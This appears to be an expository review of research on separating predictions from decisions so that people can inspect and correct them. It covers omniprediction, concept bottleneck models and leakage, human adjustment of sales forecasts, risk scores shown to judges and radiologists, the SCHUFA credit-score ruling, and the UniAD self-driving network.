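Early methods needed a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) brought the requirement close to that of training for a single known loss function, for a family of loss functions that includes many non-convex ones. Its method uses a weaker form of calibration, which requires only that forecasts above and below each threshold be right on average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the corresponding rate for multicalibration. The table shows how the data requirements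 depend on ε, for comparison rules of a given complexity.

| Goal | Data needed grows like | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for one known cost | 1/ε² | 4 times the data |
| An omnipredictor, by a 2023 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| An omnipredictor, by Okoroafor and colleagues' method | About 1/ε² | About 4 times |
| The same, with faster computation | About 1/ε⁴ | About 16 times |
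| A multicalibrated predictor | About 1/ε³ | About 8 times |

Okoroafor and colleagues' omnipredictor picks at random from a collection of predictors for each forecast, so the same patient could receive two different forecasts. That would make it awkward for an overseer to investigate a complaint. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a version without this randomness. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two outcomes.

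The guarantee is relative to the comparison rules, so if all of them are poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. It also covers changes in costs, but not changes in the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, these methods are designed to handle a café starting to buy leftover bread, which changes the costs but not the demand. If road works halve demand, the old probabilities are wrong, and calibration on past days cannot show whether the manager's corrected forecast is any better. The same is true if people change their behavior because of the forecast.

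## Experiments that correct a model's intermediate predictions

Researchers can test whether correcting an intermediate prediction helps by changing it and seeing whether the final answer improves. They have mostly done this with concept bottleneck models, in which one network predicts features that a person can name, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray or the color of a bird's wing, and a second network decides from those features alone. The features describe what is already there rather than forecast what will happen, but an overseer can inspect and correct them in the same way as forecasts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed spur is only a flaw in the image can change that value, and the second network then works out a new answer.

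### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this older design into a general method and compared three ways of training it. Independent training fits each half on its own. The first half learns to predict the labelled features from images, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true features. In sequential training, the second half learns from the first half's predictions instead, mistakes included. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimizing

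$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{features}}$$

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to feature accuracy. When λ is zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and nothing in training rewards a match between its middle layer and the named features.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten features for grading arthritis from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 yes-or-no features for telling 200 species apart. Before any correction, the errors were:

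| Training | Typical X-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named features therefore did not make predictions less accurate on X-rays. On birds, it raised the error rate by 6.5 percentage points with independent training and 2.4 with joint training. But when the researchers put the birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of them, compared with 48% for both the independent and joint models.

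To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted features with their recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray features cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained the most on both data sets. Its second half had learned from true values, so corrections gave it the same kind of input. The other models had learned from predictions, which follow a different distribution. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reported that the independent model's X-ray error was 0.16 with all ten true values.

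Correction can even increase a model's error, as it did slightly when Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint X-ray model and replaced its predicted features with the true values.

### When a feature value is partly a code

Suppose a jointly trained model gives a bone spur a value of 0.7 when arthritis is moderate and 0.9 when it is severe. Both values correctly indicate a spur, but the second half of the model has learned to use the difference between them. If a radiologist confirms the spur in a moderate case by entering 1, the model's answer changes to severe, even though she agreed with it about the spur. In this problem, called leakage, the middle layer carries information about the answer that its labels don't describe. The problem stays hidden until someone makes a correction, as with the forecast of 10 and 16 minutes for the two roads.

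Margeloiu and colleagues detected leakage by training X-ray models with only one feature each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single feature gives errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models with one feature had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the single predicted value carried much of the information about the grade, whichever feature it was supposed to represent.

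In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage in sequential training too. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two features, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They removed every four and five from the data, so the true features were always "no" and could support only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%. The predicted probability that a digit is a four depends on how much it resembles a four, and the second half of the model had learned to use small differences in these probabilities.

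An independently trained second half could not have learned this, because it would have been trained only on "no". Training a predictor without regard to the decision is therefore not enough to keep the two separate. The decision rule must also interpret the prediction literally, as the route optimizer does when it treats 22 minutes as 22 minutes. Even so, *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports severe leakage in independently trained models on one data set, and this leakage made corrections less effective.

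Leakage gets worse when the list of features is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had labelled features for only two of them. Those two features determine the answer half the time, and guessing the rest gives 75% accuracy overall. Joint training exceeded 90% by encoding information about the third number in the features for the other two.

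### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted feature ĉ reveals about the answer y than the true feature c does:

$$\text{Leakage} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the digit test, the true features carry no information about the answer, so any information about it in the predicted values counts as leakage.

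A model can make accurate predictions and still respond poorly to corrections. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a small synthetic data set, and both got about 99% of the features and 99% of the answers right. They then replaced every predicted feature with its true value. One model did as well as a second half (the part that predicts answers from features) trained on true values, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score is therefore a useful warning, but an overseer would still need to test corrections directly.

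Giving feature accuracy more weight in joint training reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Rounding every feature to yes or no removes the extra information encoded in the exact values, but it also discards the model's uncertainty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that rounded models started out much less accurate and improved slowly when a corrector fixed only a few features. Its method penalizes extra information in the middle layer during training, and the accuracy of models trained this way rose with each group of features corrected.

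A model with less leakage also gives the corrector more influence. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that relied more on their named features improved more when the corrections were right and got worse by a larger amount when they were wrong.

### Choosing what to correct

A radiologist doesn't have time to check 112 features per image. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier policy for choosing which features to correct. It halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when the features were chosen at random. Features also differ in how much expertise they take to check. In the chest X-rays used by *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), anyone can spot a fracture, but some features need a radiologist.

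Letting one correction update related features also saves effort. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) treats each image as a mixture of hidden types. Suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to either of two types. In one, 90% of birds have hooked beaks and 90% have talons, and in the other, 10% have each. The model at first gives talons a 50% chance. If a person confirms a hooked beak, the first type becomes 90% likely and the chance of talons rises to 82%. Park's method gained more from corrections than the rival methods on all four data sets tested.

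### Bottlenecks in language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of over 33,000 named concepts. On average, its benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in performance from adding the concept layer stayed roughly constant as models grew. But the layer also has an unnamed channel for whatever the concepts miss, so information can reach the output without passing through any named concept.

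Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could fix its medical mistakes. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, the model recognized 47 and missed 85. The researchers found the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of danger and set them to various levels. The best setting fixed 17 of the missed cases but broke 25 of the 47 correct ones. Changing random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29, which was not significantly different. Unexpectedly, the best setting switched the danger concepts off, so their names were a poor guide to the effect of changing them.

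This was a harsh test, because a program chose the concepts by statistical association and nobody checked which ones were wrong for a particular patient. The result is still a reason not to assume that people can control a model's output by correcting a named concept.

*Chat-CBM* uses a language model that wasn't trained on the task to make the final prediction from the features. On data sets without feature labels, another language model corrected the features one at a time. Within five corrections, Chat-CBM was more accurate than earlier bottleneck models, but those models had received no corrections.

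### Imperfect correctors and missing features

Most of these experiments use a simulated corrector who is always right. Koh and colleagues warn that their bird results are optimistic for this reason. They also took each bird's "true" features from what is typical of its species, so every correction partly revealed the species. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar problem. Its model identifies a flower's species from a written caption. Adding one feature typical of the correct species to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% on the species the model most often got wrong. A person who didn't already know the species could not have chosen that feature so reliably.

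In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested less ideal conditions with pictures of fictional robots of two types. An ordinary network classified 88% of the pictures correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a basic concept bottleneck model before and after a simulated expert corrected every feature the model was uncertain about. The expert was right about each feature 80% of the time.

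| Source of the features | No correction | Perfect corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true classification rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| A list people might compile from examples | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by a machine | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Features chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

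With the right features and a perfect corrector, the bottleneck model beat the ordinary network by four points. With the simulated expert, it did best, at 88.6%, when the expert corrected at most one feature per robot, because further corrections introduced more of the expert's mistakes.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but it was much less useful because its mistakes clustered on whether a robot had knees, the feature that most often needed correcting. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much their corrections will help.

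In the second row, the list of features is incomplete. The examples covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Correcting every listed feature couldn't supply the missing ones, so the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

In the last two rows, even perfect corrections lowered accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by replacing each feature value with the model's prediction, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though the rounding didn't change any feature's meaning.

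A different design, which represents each feature with many numbers instead of one, kept about 85% accuracy with machine-made labels. But corrections did not change that accuracy, partly because the model was rarely uncertain enough about a feature to prompt a correction. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still barely respond to an overseer's corrections.

Removing an unreliable feature can also remove the overseer's best opportunity to help. When the researchers stopped the model from using the knee feature, which it could detect no better than chance, its accuracy before correction went up. But correcting the other features added only one or two points of accuracy, compared with about eight from correction when the model could use the knee feature.

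The separation did much better on a task made of many simple checks. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on validating completed Sudoku boards, with a board passed to a person whenever a model could not meet a 99% accuracy target. With clear images, the basic bottleneck model handled about 80% of boards alone, while the ordinary network handled under 3%. The bottleneck model could learn to check each row, column and block, then learn separately how to combine the results. The designers knew every feature in advance and could label it automatically, whereas in medicine experts have to choose the features and label thousands of images before training starts.

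## Studies of people who correct forecasts, override decisions or follow risk scores

Most of the correctors in the concept bottleneck experiments were programs that were given the right answer. Demand forecasting in companies is a harder test, because planners have long adjusted computer forecasts by hand, and later sales show whether each change helped.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

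*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Each company used software to forecast sales from past sales, and planners changed a forecast if they thought it left out something, such as a promotion. On average, these changes made forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward changes were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

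A working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the average errors before and after the planners' changes, as a percentage of actual sales. These averages leave out the most extreme cases.

| Companies | Direction of change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
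| Three manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Three manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a minority of the changes went badly wrong. About a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, and these added 44 percentage points to the error on average. Small upward changes were less reliable than large ones. Sales exceeded the software's forecast in only 55% of cases among the smaller half of the changes, compared with 74% among the larger half.

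Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings. They think large changes do better because planners need nerve to make a change that senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so they wait until they have solid information. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad upward changes to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

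They calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining changes would have cut the average error by over 20 percentage points, instead of 3.6. That comparison overstates the benefit of the ban, because the larger figure is an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than double what the planners achieved. But a company that never raised a forecast would run short of stock at every promotion the software's forecasts didn't account for.

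The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error, mainly because its staff were often choosing how much to stock instead of forecasting demand. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They still called the result a forecast, so other managers could easily have read it as expected sales. In interviews, forecasters at all four companies had said that accuracy was one of their aims.

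If the bakery's manager did this, she would raise the forecast from 100 loaves to 120 to avoid empty shelves. The ordering rule would then add its own 20 and order 140. The software would still have separate fields for the forecast and the order, but she would have put part of the decision into the forecast.

The planners were also correcting fairly crude forecasts, which mostly extrapolated each product's own history. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a smaller average error than either the software or the staff. A modern predictor that already uses promotions and weather leaves a planner less to add. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners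 made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

A separate forecast does make these habits measurable, and so partly correctable. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets improved the adjusted forecasts with a statistical procedure that removed the planners' usual bias. A company can do this only if it keeps the original forecast, the changed one and the outcome. It would learn more if it also kept the reason for each change. Fildes and Goodwin report a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies the two researchers observed did so effectively.

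### Asking only for what the model does not know

A planner who enters a complete forecast must estimate what an ordinary day would bring, which the algorithm probably does better, and then adjust for the event that only she knows about. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking only how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use.

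Suppose the bakery's manager is typically off by about 15 loaves when she judges the effects of weather and the calendar, and by about 10 when she judges the effect of road works. If these errors are random and independent, her complete forecast will typically be off by √(15² + 10²), or about 18 loaves. If she estimates only the effect of the road works, she will typically be off by about 10, and the system can add her estimate to its own forecast for an ordinary day.

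The benefit depends on where her errors come from. If she misjudges the road works by 30 loaves, her complete forecast will be off by about 34, so the narrower question helps much less. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the narrower question's advantage grows with people's random error in using public data and shrinks with their random error in using private information. A perfectly consistent person would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

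The narrower question works only if the manager knows what the algorithm has already taken into account. It also requires her to stop averaging her own prediction with the algorithm's at a fixed weight, which seems to come naturally. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to do this whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

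Suppose the manager always averages her own prediction with the algorithm's. On the day of the road works, she expects 50 and the algorithm forecasts 100, so she enters 75, which is still far too high. On an ordinary day, the algorithm's forecast of 100 is good, but she has a hunch that sales will be 80, so she enters 90 and makes the forecast worse. Her changes are too small when she has real information and too large when she doesn't. The manufacturers' downward changes fit this pattern, since 47% were in the right direction but too small, while 25% were too large. Their upward changes don't, because about as many were too large as too small.

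Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people departed from the algorithm more sensibly when they could see which data it used, even if they couldn't see how it used them. A short list of inputs might therefore help the road works manager as much as a fuller explanation of the model.

### Overriding a removal and correcting a forecast

The forecasting studies mostly measure accuracy, but businesses aim for profit. Two field experiments with merchants who buy car parts for American stores measured profit directly. Merchants could reject a finished decision in the first experiment and change the forecast behind it in the second.

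*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer whose software chose underperforming products to remove from the shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the software forecast demand for each item in each store from local car registrations, weather and past sales. Merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. For 12 months, the company followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

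Kesavan and Kushwaha found that when merchants at a car parts retailer overrode its software, profitability fell by 5.77% overall but rose by more than 23% for new products. Most of the products were mature or declining, and overrides on those lost money. Kesavan and Kushwaha explain the difference by the information available to the merchants and the software. New parts have little sales history for the software to learn from, but merchants talk regularly with the parts makers, who see early demand that the retailer doesn't because owners get repairs through the dealer while their cars are under warranty.

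In the second experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still made the stocking decision. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with no human changes. The trial covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers, according to the web appendix. Only 521 of the products were new. If new products had earned about as much each as the others, their profit would have had to rise by roughly 165% to produce the whole improvement, so the merchants probably helped with established products too.

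Correcting the forecast could plausibly work better than overriding the decision, because an override can turn a small correction into a complete reversal. Suppose a shelf space would earn $50 a year if it held another product, and the software predicts that the part now there will sell twice a year at a profit of $20 per sale. It recommends removing the part, because $40 is less than $50. A merchant has good reason to expect 10% more sales. If she enters the higher forecast, the expected profit rises to $44 and the software still recommends removal. If she can only accept or reject the recommendation, she may keep the part because she correctly believes the forecast is too low, and lose $6 a year.

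The two results don't prove this explanation. The merchants faced different decisions, removing products in one trial and setting stock in the other, and the algorithms, products and periods may also have differed. A proper comparison would give similar merchants the same products and randomly assign some to change the forecast and others to change the order. It would also have to track profit, because Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast did not necessarily raise profit.

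### Forecasting first and ordering second

People can also separate prediction from decision without an algorithm. Lee and Siemsen, in *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*, ran three laboratory experiments on ordering problems like the bakery's, in which unsold stock and missed sales both cost money. Some participants chose an order directly. Others gave a forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and a service level (the probability of having enough stock), and those three answers determined the order.

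Splitting the task could improve the orders, but not always. One exception was products whose best service level was below 50%. Suppose the bakery makes €0.30 on each bun it sells and loses €0.60 on each one left over. The best service level is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.60), or one third. With average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 29, the bakery should order about 88 buns and expect to sell out on most days. People don't like planning to sell out, and in Lee and Siemsen's study they set service levels too high. A manager who asked for 80% would order about 124 buns.

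Splitting the task also did worse than ordering directly when demand was very uncertain, because people's separate judgments contained too much random error. For the bread that needs a service level of 75.5%, a manager who judged the standard deviation to be 60 loaves instead of 29 would order 141 loaves instead of 120, even with a perfect forecast of average demand. Someone who ordered directly might not have made that mistake, because she would not have had to estimate the standard deviation.

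When the researchers also showed suggested quantities, splitting the task worked better more generally. This favors a design in which software supplies a starting point for each part and the person changes only what she has reason to change. It also supports Fildes and Goodwin's advice to the retailer, whose forecasters were judging promotions and safety stock at the same time. Fildes and Goodwin recommended forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

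Park, Lee and Siemsen (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, had one participant prepare the forecast and another set the service level. Dividing the work this way improved performance when the task was more difficult. For difficult tasks, it therefore seems better to divide the separate judgments between people than to ask one person for all of them. This suits organizations where different departments already handle forecasting and stock policy, although the departments still have to agree on what the forecast means.

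### Judges and radiologists who see a forecast

In courts and hospitals, a professional often sees an algorithm's forecast and then makes the whole decision herself. No system recalculates the decision if she disagrees with the forecast. She has to mentally combine the forecast with everything else she knows.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran the first field experiment in a court on how risk scores affect a judge's decisions. The judge decided whether people who had just been arrested could go free on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or had to post cash bail. In a randomly selected set of cases, the judge received a recommendation along with the Public Safety Assessment, which is a set of risk scores.

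The assessment has two parts, like the bakery's system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that it first produces three risk scores. A fixed formula then combines these with other information, such as the local area's resources and tolerance for misbehavior, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge saw both the scores and the recommendation, so the trial can't show which of them had an effect, or whether the judge would have used the scores differently without the recommendation.

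Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that this material had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The later analysis found that the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate, and that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge. This may be because the scores rely on age and criminal record, which the judge could already see in the file along with information the scores did not use.

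Even this much is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. Random assignment helps because the cases with and without the assessment are otherwise alike, so any difference in the judge's error rate must come from the assessment. The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers had to infer from the other two groups how well it could have done.

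In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI didn't have, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

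Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes radiologists made when updating their beliefs. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the X-ray. After reading it, the radiologist puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the disease is present, and so does the AI. If the two had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both were responding to the same shadow, the AI's reading would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 80%.

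Now suppose the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent but gives it too little weight, so that it only doubles her odds. She ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too confident if the evidence is shared and not confident enough if it is independent. The two mistakes don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated AI would not prevent either one. To combine the readings properly, she would need to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, which she can't learn from the probability alone.

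Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will decide better simply because they can see a forecast, but a weaker one to letting them correct it, because the radiologists gained from information that the AI lacked, just as the merchants did with new parts. Under Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's proposal, a radiologist would estimate only how far the patient's history should move the AI's probability. She would not need to combine two readings of the same image, but this approach has yet to be tried with radiologists.

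### Showing a forecast or recommending an action

A recommendation contains less information than a forecast. If an algorithm recommends treatment for patients whose risk is above 20%, the recommendation could mean a risk of 21% or 95%. A doctor with a reason to lower the estimate by ten points would need to know which, because the change would bring only the first below the threshold. But a recommendation is quicker to use, and the algorithm applies the threshold the same way every time.

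*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested medical staff on time-critical cases with no AI support, with information compiled by an AI, and with that information plus a recommendation. Staff were more likely to decide correctly with the information and recommendation than with no support, but this result doesn't show how much the recommendation added to the information. Participants rated both kinds of support as more effective than none. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, but that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

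*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave two groups of people visual puzzles along with an AI's answer. The first group saw only the answer, while the second also saw the probability the AI assigned to every option. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The groups also differed in the source of the answers, with the first seeing a mixture from two AI systems and the second seeing answers from just one of them. Both groups saw an answer, so the study tests the effect of adding probabilities to a recommendation rather than replacing it with a forecast.

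In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from an image whether someone was over or under 21, with an AI telling them which was more likely. They didn't necessarily treat this advice as evidence of a known strength, which is understandable when "more likely" could mean 51% or 99%. The paper proposes a future experiment that directly compares an explicit recommendation with a calibrated probability.

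A brief search turned up no study that also varies how the model was trained. Such a study would need four groups, two working with a separately trained predictor and two with a decision-trained one. In each pair, one group would correct the forecast and the other would override the decision. The training could easily change the result, because adding correct information to a decision-trained forecast can make the decision worse, as with the delay on the van's route. The 4.92% gain from changing forecasts may therefore not carry over to a predictor trained on the profit from its own decisions.

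### When a credit score becomes the decision

In principle, a credit agency forecasts whether an applicant will repay, and a bank decides whether to lend. A German bank refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ, who then asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

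European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

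According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the Court relied on the German court's description that, in practice, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked. The bank would have to explain the score but generally wouldn't have the information to do so. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

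Under the ruling, whether prediction is separate from decision depends on how the score is used in practice. SCHUFA and the bank were different companies with different jobs, but that made little difference to an applicant whose score determined the outcome. The same would be true inside one company if a loan officer had the authority to depart from the score but always followed it without exercising any judgment.

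The score could still be a good forecast. SCHUFA could compare it with what borrowers later repaid, although the record would leave out people who never got a loan. Separating prediction from decision can therefore let people check a forecast even when no person has real control over individual decisions, but an overseer has to check for that control separately.

Counting how often decisions match the score is not enough to measure reliance on it, because a careful officer may reach the same answer from the same facts. In the pretrial trial, when the judge decided without seeing the assessment, the judge and the formula both favored a signature bond in 54.1% of cases. In another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond when the formula would have recommended cash bail. A bank could measure its officers' reliance in the same way, by withholding the score in a random sample of applications and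 checking how much their decisions changed.

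## Self-driving cars: experiments and crash investigations

Engineers can check a self-driving car's forecast of a pedestrian's path within seconds, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. But engineers can do this only if they built the car to make forecasts and record them.

### Three ways to build a driving system

In a modular system, one program detects objects, a second forecasts their paths, a third plans a route around them, and a fourth steers and brakes. Each passes a short, readable message to the next, such as "cyclist, 20 meters ahead, moving left". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists Boss, Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a US government driving contest, as a modular system. The opposite extreme is a single policy that turns camera images directly into steering. Nvidia's PilotNet learned to do this by imitating human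 drivers.

Some networks fall between the two. Engineers train them as a whole but also train them to produce readable intermediate outputs. Hu, Yang and colleagues built the best-known one, UniAD, for a public collection of recorded drives (*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Several earlier systems produced some of the same outputs, but UniAD combined the full set in one network. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a conceptual turning point.

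UniAD first combines its camera images into a view from above. It then detects and tracks road users, maps the lanes and the drivable area, forecasts each road user's path, and predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. Finally, it plans the car's own positions over the next three seconds. The parts of the network that carry out these steps mostly exchange long lists of learned numbers, which the network can also decode into boxes, lane lines and paths that a person can read.

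The training resembles joint training of a concept bottleneck model, because each readable output has its own target, as does the plan. This kept the outputs about as accurate as they would have been if trained separately. On a standard tracking score with a maximum of 1, Hu and colleagues measured 0.348 when they trained tracking by itself and 0.358 in the complete system.

### What the intermediate tasks contributed

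Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network without the intermediate tasks to test whether those tasks improve the plan. The table gives the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions, and the share of plans that would have led to a collision.

| Version | Distance from the human's route | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
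| All tasks, each with a separate output | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and path forecasts feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus predicted occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Readable outputs alone did not help. The network in the second row, which shares its early layers among the tasks but gives each a separate output, planned slightly worse than the network with no intermediate tasks. The plans improved when the planner could use what the other parts had learned. Tracking and mapping together also reduced the average error of the path forecasts from 0.815 to 0.736 meters.

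Most of the drop in collisions came with predicted occupancy, which UniAD uses in an unusually direct way. After the network proposes a plan, a short optimization program adjusts it to minimize

$$f(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}_t)$$

Here τ̂ is the network's plan, τ is the adjusted plan, and Ô is the network's map of predicted occupied ground at each time t. The first term keeps the car near the original plan. The second is a penalty D that grows as the car gets closer to occupied ground. The two λs weight the two terms.

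This last step is an ordinary forecast and decision rule inside a network trained as a whole. In a separate test, adding it cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but moved the plans about 7 centimeters farther from the human driver's route. So part of UniAD's advantage over a single policy comes from a rule that engineers wrote by hand and can change without retraining.

An overseer who corrects the occupancy map would change only this last adjustment, because the network makes its first plan from the learned lists of numbers. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the tracker missed some objects or badly misjudged their direction, yet the plan remained reasonable. This is good for safety, but it means the plan used information missing from the readable outputs, as in the models with leakage.

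The collision figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. *ActiveAD* (2024) points out that UniAD's scoring counted collisions with vehicles but not with pedestrians, so the true rate may be higher. The tests were also open-loop, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), meaning that the system planned from a recorded drive and its plans did not affect the recording. If its plan would put the car 20 centimeters too far left, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the car would be 20 centimeters to the left and would have to recover.

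### Comparisons since UniAD

*LaWanle* (2026) tested leading driving models on simple turns. UniAD passed 2 of 46 turns on one benchmark, 10 of 109 on another and 393 of 688 on a third, where it did better than any other model. On the first benchmark it reached only 30 of the 46 turns, which suggests that the test was closed-loop, meaning the model's output controlled the car, because a car in a replayed recording would reach every turn.

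Because UniAD has readable outputs, the researchers could trace some of its errors to a particular part. On nearly straight stretches of road, the network still planned a turn, and it turned too far about half the time. The hand-written adjustment caused a different error by moving single points on the network's smooth curve by more than a meter, which left kinks in the plan.

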